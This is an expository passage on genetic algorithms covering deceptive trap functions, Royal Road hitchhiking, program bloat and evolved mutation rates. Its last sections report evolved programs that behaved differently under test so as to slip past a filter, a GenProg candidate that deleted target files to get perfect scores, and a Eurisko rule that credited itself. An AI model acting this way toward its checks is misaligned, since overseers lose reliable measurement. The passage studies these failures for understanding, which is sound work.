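Someone who knows which bits form each trap can solve ten four-bit traps in 160 evaluations by trying all 16 settings of each. Several algorithms therefore try to discover or use these groups of bits. Early attempts reordered the bits during the search, but *An Investigation of Messy Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg, Deb and Korb, 1990) reports that this had not proved powerful enough and cites theoretical work suggesting that it was too slow.

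A messy genetic algorithm tags each bit with its position, as in Whitley's encoding, but its strings can also vary in length. If a bit appears twice, the algorithm uses the leftmost copy. If a bit is missing, the algorithm takes its value from a template, which is a complete, locally optimal string. A short combination of bits therefore stands out only if it improves on the template.

The search starts with every possible combination of k bits. At first, only selection acts on them, so good combinations multiply before anything breaks them up. The algorithm then cuts strings apart and splices them together until they cover the whole problem. In the 1989 experiment, this method repeatedly solved the 30-bit problem that the standard algorithm had failed to solve. The main drawback is the size of the initial population, which is 32,480 combinations for 30 bits and k = 3, and about 1.46 million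 for 40 bits and k = 4.

The gene-pool optimal mixing evolutionary algorithm (GOMEA), which dates from 2011, goes through a list of groups of positions. For each group, it copies another population member's bits at those positions into the current string and keeps the change only if the score rises. If the groups match the traps, a string that has 1111 in one trap can't lose it, because any different bits there would lower the score.

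A group that spans two traps removes this protection. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, 2024) gives an example with three-bit traps, which score 2 − u when the number of ones, u, is less than three, and 3 for 111. Replacing 111011 with 000000 raises the score from 3 to 4, so GOMEA accepts the change and loses the solved trap.

Qiao also derived upper bounds on the number of evaluations for m traps of k bits each. With the correct groups and a large enough population, GOMEA needs O(m³2^k) evaluations with high probability, where O means that the formula omits constant factors. The bound is O(ln m · (mk)^k) for a simpler algorithm that has a single string, flips each bit with probability 1/(mk), and keeps the result unless it is worse.

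For ten four-bit traps, the two formulas give 16,000 and about 5.9 million. The formulas leave out constants, so these numbers aren't predictions, and a higher upper bound doesn't by itself prove that an algorithm is slower. But the mutation-only algorithm does take a long time here. If nine traps are solved and one is stuck at 0000, it has to flip exactly those four bits, which takes about 6.4 million attempts on average.

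Qiao gives GOMEA the correct groups and does not count the work of learning them. Yu and colleagues address that problem with a procedure that they say is not a genetic algorithm, although it works on similar principles. It starts with random strings and tests sets of positions, smallest first. For each set, it tries every setting in every string and fixes the bits if the same setting is always best. In a four-bit trap, no set of one, two or three bits passes this test, because all 1s is best in strings where the trap's other bits are all 1s, and all 0s is best in the other strings. The full set of four passes because 1111 is always best.

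They prove that the number of evaluations grows only polynomially with the length of the string if each bit depends on a limited number of others. The proof assumes that there is a single best string and that no dependencies appear only when several bits change together. Its general guarantee is also very loose. For dependencies like those in a four-bit trap, it requires more than 2^80 random strings, although about 100 would nearly always be enough for ten separate traps.

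### The same scores under another encoding or operator

Deception depends jointly on a function, its encoding and the operators that search it. Liepins and Vose showed that the encoding matters by giving a re-encoding rule that turns a family of fully deceptive functions into fully easy ones. The rule also works on the four-bit trap. If a string in the new encoding has an even number of 1s, it represents the original string made of its first three bits followed by a 0. If it has an odd number of 1s, its first three bits are flipped and followed by a 1.

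The new string 0000 still stands for 0000, but 0001 now stands for 1111, so a single mutation turns the false peak into the best string. Strings that begin with 0 now average 1.625, against 1 for those that begin with 1, and strings that end in 1 have the same advantage over those that end in 0. All 14 comparisons now favor 0001, although the 16 scores have not changed. But choosing such a rule in advance requires knowing a good deal about the function.

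Changing the operator can have a similar effect. *Examining the Role of Local Optima and Schema Processing in Genetic Search* (Rana, 1999) describes an example by Joseph Culberson in which a five-bit string's score is its number of ones. Each string mates only with its complement, and a pair's score is the higher of the two. The pair 11011 and 00100 scores 4, but crossing them at any point produces a pair that scores 3. The search can get stuck there, even though flipping single bits would lead straight to 11111. *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception* (Louis and Rawlins) gives the reverse example, a four-bit function with false peaks at 0011 and 1100. These stop a hill climber, but crossing them in the middle produces the best string, 1111.

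Qiao compared GOMEA with an ordinary genetic algorithm in which each offspring competes with its most similar parent. Both did well on eight six-bit traps with a low false peak. When Qiao raised the false peak but kept the same number of strings above it, the ordinary algorithm almost always failed, while GOMEA performed as well as before.

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) collects runtime results for another deceptive function, DeceptiveLeadingBlocks. The score depends mainly on how many consecutive blocks, starting from the left, are all ones. The next block adds a smaller amount, and it adds more when it contains fewer ones. Many standard evolutionary algorithms solve this function in O(n³) evaluations for n bits. UMDA, which draws each new population from the frequency of ones at each position, needs time exponential in its population size if that size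 is small relative to n. A variant of the compact genetic algorithm also keeps only one frequency per position, but changes it only when the evidence is statistically significant. This variant takes O(n log n) evaluations with high probability.

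## Controlled experiments on hitchhiking in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm can also do badly on a function that contains no deception. In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed a family of such functions, the Royal Road functions, and expected a genetic algorithm to do especially well on them. It did badly on the simplest one, and they traced much of its poor performance to hitchhiking.

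### The Royal Road function R1

R1 divides a 64-bit string into eight adjacent blocks of eight bits and awards 8 points for each block that consists entirely of ones. A block with even one zero earns nothing, and the string of all ones scores 64.

The schema averages are higher for the correct bit at every position. Strings with a 1 there average about 0.28 points, and strings with a 0 average about 0.22. The blocks are also short and don't interfere with one another. Mitchell and colleagues therefore expected crossover to combine blocks from different strings and lead the algorithm quickly to the optimum. They expected simple hill climbing, which changes one bit at a time, to do poorly because it would have to set many bits correctly before the score rose.

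They compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, whose rules Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, set out in full. Steepest-ascent hill climbing tries every single-bit change and takes the best one. Next-ascent hill climbing takes the first improvement it meets. Both start again from a new random string when no single change raises the score. Random-mutation hill climbing flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the result unless it scores worse. The averages come from 200 runs:

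| Algorithm | Mean evaluations to find the optimum |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Never found within 256,000 |

The two stricter hill climbers failed as expected, but the third, random-mutation hill climbing, was almost ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. They differ in how they treat ties. Flipping a bit in an unfinished block usually leaves the score unchanged, so the stricter climbers find no improvement and start again. Random-mutation hill climbing accepts the flip and keeps moving among equally good strings until all eight bits in the block happen to be ones. It then rejects any flip that would break the block.

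### How useless bits spread

The first experiments in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) used 128 strings, one-point crossover in 70% of matings, a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit, and a limit of 1.5 on any string's expected number of copies. A random string contains a given block with probability 1/256, so a starting population of 128 contains about three of the eight blocks on average, usually in one string each.

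Suppose one string has the first block complete, followed by 10110010 in the second. It scores 8, while nearly all the others score 0. Selection copies the whole string, so the four 0s in its second block multiply along with the eight useful 1s in its first. At 1.5 copies per generation, its descendants could fill the population in about 12 generations. The schema theorem predicts this growth of the first block.

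By then most of the 128 strings may have zeros in the same four places in the second block. Crossover between two of these strings can't complete the block, because neither parent has a 1 in any of those places. Mutation has to supply the 1s, and selection doesn't favor strings that have only some of them. If every string has a zero at a given position and selection doesn't act on that position, mutation takes about 69 generations to reduce the share of zeros there to 75%.

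The population can also lose blocks it has already found. If another string holds the fifth block, the first string's descendants may displace that string before crossover combines the two blocks. In the 1992 experiments, blocks very often appeared and then vanished within a generation or two, so the algorithm had to find them again.

Crossover can replace a hitchhiking zero if it cuts between the zero and the block and the other parent has a 1 at that position. For a complete first block, which occupies positions 1 to 8, the chances of such a cut are:

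| Position of the zero | Places to cut between block and zero | Chance of such a cut per mating | Chance of no such cut in 12 matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.1% | 87% |
| 16 | 8 | 8.9% | 33% |
| 32 | 24 | 26.7% | 2% |
| 64 | 56 | 62.2% | Below 0.001% |

A zero next to the block will probably stay with it throughout the 12 generations, while crossover will almost certainly separate the block from a zero at the far end. This is why hitchhiking harms neighboring blocks most, as Mitchell and colleagues observed.

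Hitchhiking therefore depends on four conditions. The algorithm gives the whole string a single score, so it can't reward the ones without also rewarding the zeros. Linkage keeps the ones and zeros together. The population is finite, so the descendants of one string can displace all the alternatives. Selection is strong enough for them to do so before crossover and mutation restore the variety.

### The cost of an idealized search

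Mitchell and colleagues analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm to find out how fast one could be without these problems. It draws a new random string at each step and saves the first one that has a complete block. Whenever a later string contains a complete block that the saved string lacks, the algorithm immediately copies that block into the saved string.

Suppose there are N blocks of K bits. A random string contains a given block with probability 1/2^K. While all N blocks are missing, one of them turns up about once in every 2^K/N strings. With N − 1 missing, the wait is about 2^K/(N − 1), and the last block takes 2^K. Adding these waits gives the expected number of evaluations:

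2^K · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ 2^K · (ln N + 0.58)

For R1 this comes to about 696. The cost grows in proportion to 2^K · ln N, ignoring the smaller term.

Random-mutation hill climbing takes longer because each new string differs from the last by only one bit, so it is a new attempt at only one block. If the string consisted of a single eight-bit block, the search would need 301.2 evaluations on average, slightly more than 2^8. With N blocks, each one receives only one mutation in N, and the search must again wait for the slowest block:

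301.2 · N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

For eight blocks this gives 6,549 evaluations, close to the 6,179 that Mitchell and colleagues measured. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to 2^K · N · ln N, so the idealized algorithm is faster by a factor of about N. Near the end of a hill-climbing run, seven of every eight mutations hit blocks that are already complete. The climber rejects those mutations, but each one still uses an evaluation.

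The idealized algorithm isn't usable in practice, because it requires advance knowledge of which blocks matter and a way to check which of them a string contains. A real genetic algorithm receives only the total score, and a score of 8 on R1 could come from any of the eight blocks. The idealized version also never loses a block or waits for crossover to cut in the right place. Its 696 evaluations are therefore a lower bound that a real genetic algorithm can't realistically be expected to reach.

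Howard and Sheppard (2004) looked for a more realistic comparison in *The Royal Road Not Taken*. Their model keeps the usual selection, crossover and mutation but treats the bits of every unfinished block as random, so zeros can't spread. Completed blocks can still disappear by chance or because strings with other blocks displace them. A second calculation also removes these random losses by using the average behavior of an infinitely large population.

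| Version of the search, with 128 strings | Mean evaluations |
|---|---|
| Real genetic algorithm | 64,490 |
| No spread of zeros | 18,432 |
| No spread of zeros and no sampling error | 3,896 |

Preventing the spread of zeros cut the search time by 71%, which is strong evidence that hitchhiking was a major cause of the poor result. The exact share might have been different if Howard and Sheppard had removed sampling error first. Hitchhiking wasn't the only cause, because the version without it still took three times as long as random-mutation hill climbing.

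### Larger populations, more variety and weaker selection

Howard and Sheppard also ran the real algorithm with different population sizes, keeping its other settings fixed. With about 8,000 strings, it needed about as few generations as their model without hitchhiking or sampling error. A larger population therefore protects against hitchhiking, but each generation then requires 8,000 evaluations. A population of around 500 strings needed the fewest evaluations in total, at 33,041. This is about half as many as with 128 strings but still five times as many as random-mutation hill climbing needed. They concluded that the algorithm's main handicap is the number of evaluations required by a population large enough to prevent hitchhiking.

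A remedy that takes less computation might be to add new strings to a small population. In *Evaluating the Seeding Genetic Algorithm*, Meadows, Riddle and colleagues generated random strings before the search began and saved a pool of the better ones. During the search, saved strings sometimes took the place of parents. With the best settings they tried in their main comparison, this method found the optimum of R1 in the equivalent of 88 generations, including the work of building the pool, while an ordinary genetic algorithm took 257.

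They also tried adding new random strings without first selecting the better ones. Neither version used mutation. At best, 676 of 1,000 runs finished within the limit, taking 556 generations on average. Only about 3% of random strings contain a complete block, so most of the new strings added variety but couldn't replace a lost block.

An unexpected result in the 1992 study led to the clearest test of selection strength. The study's function gave the same 8 points per block as R1 but added bonuses for completing certain groups of neighboring blocks: 16 points for a pair, 32 for a group of four and 64 for the whole string. Mitchell and colleagues expected the smaller bonuses to act as stepping stones. But when they removed the bonuses for pairs and groups of four, the average time to the optimum fell from 590 generations to 427. They ran each version 50 times, and the difference is about 2.7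 times its standard error.

With the bonuses, a string with a complete pair scored 32, while a string with a single block elsewhere scored 8. Without the bonuses, the string with the pair scored 16. Mitchell and colleagues tracked the share of the population that contained each block. In a typical run with the bonuses, the share with a complete pair rose quickly once the first pair appeared, while the shares of one or more other blocks fell sharply, sometimes to zero. The first pair took 28 generations on average to appear, and the first group of four took 152. Only the rewards differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that stronger selection makes hitchhiking worse.

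### Separating the blocks

Another approach is to weaken linkage. Mitchell and colleagues placed 24 bits with no effect on the score between neighboring blocks in a function called R3. With one-point crossover in 70% of matings, these spacers raise the chance of a cut between two neighboring blocks from 1.1% to 7.6%. In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly and the population kept copies of all eight blocks throughout.

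R3 also used a population of 2,000 and much weaker selection. A string without a complete block scored 1, one with at least one block scored 1.2, and one with a complete pair scored 1.4. Mitchell and colleagues did not publish detailed results for R3, and because it made three changes at once, we can't tell how much the spacers contributed. According to Howard and Sheppard, earlier experiments had found that spacers did not significantly improve the algorithm's performance on R1.

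Turning off crossover strengthens linkage, because each string is then copied whole, apart from mutations. In the 1992 study, this raised the average time from 590 generations to 1,022. But crossover also combines useful blocks from different strings, so hitchhiking may explain only part of the slowdown.

Uniform crossover removes the effect of distance between bits. Burjorjee (2012), in *Explaining Adaptation in Genetic Algorithms With Uniform Crossover*, scattered 200 relevant bits through a string of 20,000 and found no statistically significant change in the algorithm's progress. Spacers would make no difference to such an algorithm. Burjorjee did not test hitchhiking, though, and uniform crossover has a drawback on R1 because it separates the eight ones of a completed block as readily as it separates the block from a nearby zero.

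In *The Cooperative Royal Road*, Ochoa, Lutton and Burke avoided this trade-off by dividing the string among several populations. With eight populations, each evolves one block of R1. To score a candidate, the algorithm combines it with the current best member of every other population and evaluates the complete string. A zero in the second block can't spread with a useful first block, because no candidate contains both blocks.

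This method is called cooperative coevolution. The table compares average results over 50 runs for a standard genetic algorithm and for cooperative coevolution with the best number of populations in each case. R2 is R1 with extra rewards for pairs and groups of four.

| Function and string length | Standard algorithm | Cooperative coevolution |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 64 bits | 22,780 | 11,410 |
| R1, 256 bits | 215,090 | 85,150 |
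| R2, 64 bits | 24,130 | 11,560 |
| R2, 256 bits | 327,860 | 87,620 |

The extra rewards in R2 greatly slowed the standard algorithm on the longer string but had almost no effect on coevolution. We would expect this if the rewards do harm by helping one part of the string displace the others. But besides changing linkage, coevolution in effect gives each part of the string its own score. The algorithm scores all members of a population with the same partners, so any difference between their scores comes from their own bits.

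The best arrangement usually gave each population two blocks instead of one. Ochoa and colleagues explain that if a mutation breaks one of the two blocks, the string still has the other, and crossover can easily restore the pair. Their standard algorithm needed only about a third as many evaluations on R1 as Mitchell and colleagues' did. It used a smaller population, a higher mutation rate and a different selection method, so the size of the original deficit depended heavily on these settings.

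### Changing the function to favor the genetic algorithm

Mitchell and colleagues next tested R4, a function with 16 blocks, no spacers and the same weak rewards as R3. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill climbing took about the same time to complete their first block. The genetic algorithm was then much faster at completing a pair of blocks and a group of four, and it completed a group of four about twice as often as hill climbing. Neither completed a group of eight, which is half the string, within a million evaluations.

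The weaker rewards should reduce hitchhiking, but they also make the problem harder for random-mutation hill climbing. Once a string has one complete block, a second adds no fitness unless the two form a rewarded pair. The hill climber can complete a block and then lose it with no drop in fitness, which couldn't happen on R1. The result on R4 therefore doesn't show how much of the genetic algorithm's advantage came from less hitchhiking.

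Belding deliberately made the problem harder for hill climbers by starting from R2-style rewards and adding 16 "potholes," each of which lowers the score by 0.1 points. A complete block incurs this penalty if either of the two nearest bits in its partner block is also a 1. The reward for completing both blocks far exceeds the penalties, but a hill climber that never accepts a lower score usually can't reach it.

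The genetic algorithm, with 512 strings, found the optimum in 48 of 50 runs, averaging 65,063 evaluations in the successful runs. Four hill climbers never found it, and random-mutation hill climbing completed a pair in only two runs. Belding then made a small change, letting random-mutation hill climbing accept any loss of up to 0.1 points. With this change, it found the optimum in all 50 runs, after 6,244 evaluations on average, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm. The change relied on knowing the depth of the potholes. Losing a useful block always lowered the score by at least 0.8 points, so the hill climber still rejected those losses.

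These are toy functions, and researchers chose their blocks and rewards by hand. Mitchell and Forrest say the Royal Road functions aren't meant to be realistic. Their simplicity lets researchers follow every useful block through a run, but it also makes the results sensitive to the design. On R1, for example, a block earns nothing until it is complete, so selection doesn't act directly against a hitchhiking zero in an unfinished block, as it would if every additional 1 raised the score. The experiments show how hitchhiking works and what changes its strength, but they don't measure how often it slows down searches on practical problems.

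### Failures with other causes

In the late 1980s Reiko Tanese found that genetic algorithms did worse than hill climbing on another set of artificial functions. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, repeated some of Tanese's experiments to find out why. They used functions built from 32 Walsh terms, each covering eight positions, with signs chosen so that every term adds to the score of a hidden best string.

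They tested several possible explanations, with 20 functions for each version:

| Version | Runs that found the optimum | Average best score, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 32 bits | 0 | 88.1% |
| Genetic algorithm without crossover, 32 bits | 0 | 88.4% |
| Genetic algorithm, each term within ten adjacent bits | 0 | 92.3% |
| Hill climbing, 32 bits | 0 | 95.4% |
| Genetic algorithm, 128 bits | 19 | 99.97% |
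| Genetic algorithm without crossover, 128 bits | 17 | 99.85% |
| Hill climbing, 128 bits | 20 | 100% |

Moving the positions in each term closer together, so that crossover was less likely to separate them, helped only a little. Turning off crossover made no significant difference. The terms cancel out when averaged over any schema that fixes fewer than eight bits, so all such schemata have the same average score and crossover has no small building blocks to combine.

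Lengthening the strings from 32 to 128 bits helped most, because the terms then overlapped less. On average, each position belongs to eight terms in a 32-bit string but only two in a 128-bit string. In the shorter string, a flip that satisfies one term may therefore leave several others unsatisfied. Forrest and Mitchell concluded that overlap was the main cause of the failure and that the lack of information from small schemata was a secondary cause.

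As on R1, the population lost its variety early. The genetic algorithm found its best 32-bit string after 31 generations on average and did not improve on it in the rest of the 200-generation run. But each bit that spread typically helped some terms and hurt others, so it was not a useless hitchhiker, and separating it from its neighbors would not have resolved the conflict. Tanese had found that dividing the population into smaller, independent groups often gave better results, and Forrest and Mitchell agreed with her explanation that different groups could settle on different compromises.

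Goldberg had suggested that deception might explain the genetic algorithm's poor performance on the Tanese functions. Forrest and Mitchell proved that, for any choice of positions to fix, at least one of the schemata with the highest average score contains the best string, so the functions can't be fully deceptive. Other schemata tied for the highest average may still lead away from the best string. Whether that counts as a milder form of deception depends on how the definition treats ties.

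## Evolved programs that changed how the search treated them: experiments and reported cases

The useless zeros in the Royal Road experiments had no effect on the search procedure. In some other evolutionary searches, part of a candidate changes how the search treats that candidate, without any intent. It can influence the variation operator that alters the candidate's copies, the inheritance rule that decides which parts each copy receives, or the evaluation that produces the candidate's score.

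### Useless code that absorbs crossover

In genetic programming, crossover replaces a piece of one computer program with a piece of another. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, recorded its effect on programs' scores in an early generation of one run. Most often the score became much worse, and the next most common result was no change.

Many swaps have no effect because evolved programs contain a lot of code that does nothing. Two instructions may cancel out, such as a step left followed by a step right, or a program may contain a branch that never runs:

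if 2 < 1 then (inert code) else (working code)

Researchers call such code an intron, after the non-coding stretches of DNA. The program behaves the same whatever crossover puts into the inert branch above. If the branch makes up most of the program, most swaps land there and leave the working code unchanged.

Nordin and Banzhaf expressed this in an equation that resembles the schema theorem but applies to whole programs. Let C_e be the length of a program's working code, C_a its total length, and p_d the probability that a crossover in working code lowers the score. For a program that scores f, with p_c and f_mean as in that theorem:

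next share ≈ current share · f/f_mean · [1 − p_c · p_d · C_e/C_a]

They called f times the bracketed term the program's effective fitness. With p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, inert code makes a large difference:

| Program | Working instructions | Total instructions | Score | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inert code | 40 | 40 | 10 | 2.8 |
| With inert code | 40 | 200 | 10 | 8.6 |
| With inert code, lower score | 40 | 200 | 5 | 4.3 |

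The last program scores half as much as the first but should leave about 50% more undamaged copies on average. The equation doesn't count copies that crossover recreates by chance, which Nordin and Banzhaf found to be rare.

A program's ratio of working code to total code falls if it gains inert code or if its working code becomes shorter. Nordin and Banzhaf looked for both changes in a population of 2,000 programs that had to fit a polynomial to ten pairs of inputs and outputs. To find inert instructions, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether any of the ten outputs changed.

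For about seven generations, the programs' scores improved quickly and their lengths changed little. The working code then shrank and stayed short, even after total length began to grow exponentially. After generation 15, crossover did less and less damage. A penalty on total length eventually removed all the inert code, but the search then failed to reach the best solution. Since the penalty also applied to useful code, this failure doesn't show that the programs needed protection from crossover.

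Code that is inert on the ten test inputs may still affect the output on others. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example of a program that should square its input but returns x² only if x is below 4, and 0 otherwise. If the tests use only the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the faulty branch never affects the score, so selection doesn't act against it directly. As before, the branch can even help the program spread, because crossover that falls within it leaves the score unchanged.

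Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1995), in *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, deliberately inserted inert segments into programs, much as the Royal Road researchers inserted spacers between blocks. These segments took over part of the role of the inert code that arises during evolution, as we would expect if that role is protection. The results also suggested that the segments could improve scores, performance on new inputs and computing time.

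*Accurate Replication in Genetic Programming* (McPhee and Miller, 1995) shows mathematically that, for certain problems, larger programs among the fit ones are more likely to have offspring that behave exactly as they do, which raises the average size. This protects whatever a program currently does, good or bad. Some of the paper's experiments agreed with this analysis, but in others the expected growth didn't appear. The paper also concludes that large inert pieces make a solution harder to find but help the population converge on it afterwards.

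Here the candidate influences the variation operator. Inert code changes how often a cut damages something, as the tagged order did in Whitley's encoding, but it doesn't change the rule for choosing where to cut.

### Other explanations for program growth

Programs in these systems often keep growing with little or no improvement in their scores, which researchers call bloat. Protection from crossover was one of the earliest explanations, but at least three others don't depend on it.

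Langdon and Poli (1997) pointed out in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that there are usually many more long programs than short ones with the same behavior. Late in a run, most of the new programs that survive only match the scores of existing ones. If the search finds such programs more or less at random, most of them will be long. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) developed this explanation in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*. The explanation assumes that, above a certain size, the proportion of programs with any given score hardly depends on length.

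Terence Soule and James Foster proposed another explanation, removal bias. Genetic programming often represents a program as a tree, with the final operation at the root and the inputs at the tips. Inert code tends to sit in small subtrees near the tips. Removing one of these does no harm, while removing a larger subtree often does. The replacement subtree is average in size either way, so the undamaged offspring tend to be larger than their parents.

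The crossover bias explanation starts from the range of sizes that crossover produces. Swapping subtrees leaves the average size of the population unchanged but creates many very small programs. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, gave a formula for the sizes that crossover produces without selection. If every function takes two inputs, the share of programs with n functions approaches:

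(1 − 2p) · C(2n + 1, n) · (1 − p)^(n+1) · pⁿ

Here C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends on the average size. At p = 0.4, programs average 14 functions, but 12% have none and 28% have at most two. Programs this small rarely solve anything, so selection favors larger ones and the average rises. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, and the process repeats.

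Several experiments help separate these explanations. Langdon and Poli evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food, and found that the programs' tendency to grow depended on selecting them by score. This result and the exact theory for subtree crossover both rule out growth from crossover alone. Subtree crossover moves code between programs without adding any, so the average size can rise only if longer programs score better. But all four explanations give a reason longer programs might score better, so this result doesn't favor any one of them.

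Langdon and Poli's companion paper, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1997), found the same growth when the search relied on mutation. Crossover bias can't explain that result, but protection still might, because inert code can absorb mutations too.

The most direct tests of whether inert code makes programs grow interfered with that code. Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, found that removing it slowed growth but didn't stop it. Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, prevented one kind of inert code from spreading, and the programs grew faster.

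Luke's *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003) offers an explanation of program growth in which inert code accumulates as a result of growth rather than causing it. A change far from the root is less likely to harm the program, whether or not the code there does anything. Such a change also tends to remove a small subtree, so the surviving offspring are larger on average.

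Luke's evidence concerns tree-shaped programs, whereas Nordin and Banzhaf evolved linear lists of instructions, which have no root or tips. Banzhaf and Langdon (2002), in *Some considerations on the reason for bloat*, used a model with neither structure. It tracks only a program's score and its amounts of working and inert code. Programs in the model grow much as they do in real runs, but because they have no shape, the model can't show whether removal bias or depth matters.

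Inert code is therefore at best a partial cause of bloat in tree programs. It may still protect the programs that contain it, and crossover did less damage as Nordin and Banzhaf's run went on, which fits this. But any process that adds inert code would also reduce that damage, so their run doesn't show that the code spread because it was protective.

### Candidates that carry their own mutation rate

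Some searches give candidates direct control over the variation operator by making the mutation rate heritable. Researchers hope that selection will then find a good rate for them. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested this with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. Programs that perform certain logical operations run faster and so copy themselves sooner.

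Each run began with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions and lasted about 15,000 generations. They first tried 15 constant mutation rates, with 50 runs at each. The best final results came at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. They then let the rate evolve, starting either above or below this value:

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (average base-10 logarithm) |
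|---|---|
| Constant at 4.6 | 14.45 |
| Evolving from 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving from 0.001 | 1.23 |

In both cases, the rate ended far below 4.6. When it started at 10, it fell past the best value and kept falling. The final fitness was then almost ten orders of magnitude lower than with the best constant rate.

Clune and colleagues showed why by putting programs with the best long-run mutation rate in direct competition with identical programs that didn't mutate. The programs without mutation drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. At 4.6 mutations per copy, only about 1% of a program's copies are exact, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A lower rate reduces this harm immediately, while the benefits of a higher rate may take hundreds of generations to appear.

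Clune and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on fitness valleys, where a population has to pass through worse candidates to reach better ones. They replaced Avida's complex scoring with a simple score based on ten binary positions so they could control the valley's width. The environment changed every 300 generations, which kept creating opportunities to improve.

With no valley or a narrow one, the evolved rates were close to the best constant rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rates fell, eventually by orders of magnitude. A lower rate makes a population less likely to cross the valley, which gives still lower rates more time to spread.

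They tested the effect of this wait separately. In a valley three steps wide, they had programs with the best mutation rate, 0.24, compete against programs with a rate of 0.06. The slower-mutating programs took over in 24 of 250 runs. When one of the faster-mutating programs started on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage no longer had to wait, the slower-mutating programs never took over.

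Programs in Avida reproduced without crossover, which should have helped high mutation rates persist. A gene for a high mutation rate gains only when it stays with the rare good mutations it causes, much like a hitchhiking gene, and crossover would often separate them. The rates still fell. They also fell with different starting programs, with changing environments, and with several other ways of letting the rate itself mutate. This makes Avida the best-controlled of these cases.

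The result helps explain why letting candidates set their own mutation rates had, according to Clune and colleagues, worked on simple problems but generally produced poor rates on harder ones. When a rate drops too early, the search can settle on a mediocre solution, a failure called premature convergence. Clune and colleagues concluded that a high constant rate will often do better on complex problems.

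Researchers had given the candidates this control. Selection then favored uses of it that benefited the next few generations but harmed the search in the long run, much as inert code can preserve a poor program.

### Programs that behaved differently during a test

The evidence that a candidate can influence its own evaluation is weaker, because it comes mainly from anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects surprising results from researchers who work with evolving programs, chosen from 90 first-hand accounts. One of the accounts came from Charles Ofria, who also took part in the mutation-rate study.

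Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs become robust to harmful mutations. To isolate this effect, he tried to prevent mutations from making the programs copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, but then began to rise again.

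Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while the inputs in the main environment varied. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, so the system measured no improvement and kept them. They then copied faster in the main environment.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some programs performed only part of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half of its descendants could then benefit in the main environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

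This can happen without any program representing the test or having an aim. Mutation produces many variants, and the filter deletes any that are visibly faster, so the only faster variants left are those whose speed didn't show during the test. Ofria had built the filter to prevent any increase in speed, but it selected for programs that behaved differently under test than elsewhere.

The account doesn't include the programs' code, the number of runs, or how often the behavior evolved. It is good evidence that this can happen, but it can't show how common it is, especially since Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises.

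The same collection includes a case in which a program changed the scoring itself. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates in one experiment by comparing their output with target files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and the scoring code treated the missing files as a perfect match. Every other candidate benefited too, so the program responsible gained no advantage and the search had no score differences to select on.

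In another GenProg experiment, a supposed repair to a sorting program always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as correctly sorted. The program exploited a badly chosen score, but it didn't alter the scoring or behave differently during the tests. Many of the best-known stories about evolved programs are of this kind, including Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which grew tall and fell over instead of walking because the score rewarded speed. These cases show that a score can reward the wrong thing, which is a separate problem from a candidate influencing its evaluation.

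A candidate can also influence which candidate gets credit for a result. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, learned rules of thumb and valued each one partly by what it had helped to discover. One rule recorded itself as the discoverer of other rules and so received a very high value. Eurisko wasn't a genetic algorithm, but it had the same weakness as the GenProg experiment, because its rules could write to the records used to evaluate them.

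### Genes that bias their own inheritance

Standard crossover gives each bit to exactly one of the two offspring, so candidates have no influence over the inheritance rule. Similarly, in most animals and plants, an organism with two versions of a gene normally passes each one to half of its eggs or sperm. A version that gets into more than half of them shows meiotic drive, named after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

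The t haplotype in mice, a well-studied example, is a block of genes that disables sperm lacking it, while sperm that carry it are immune. Most of a male carrier's offspring therefore inherit it. The block can spread even if it harms the mice, because it gains at the expense of the other version of the same genes.

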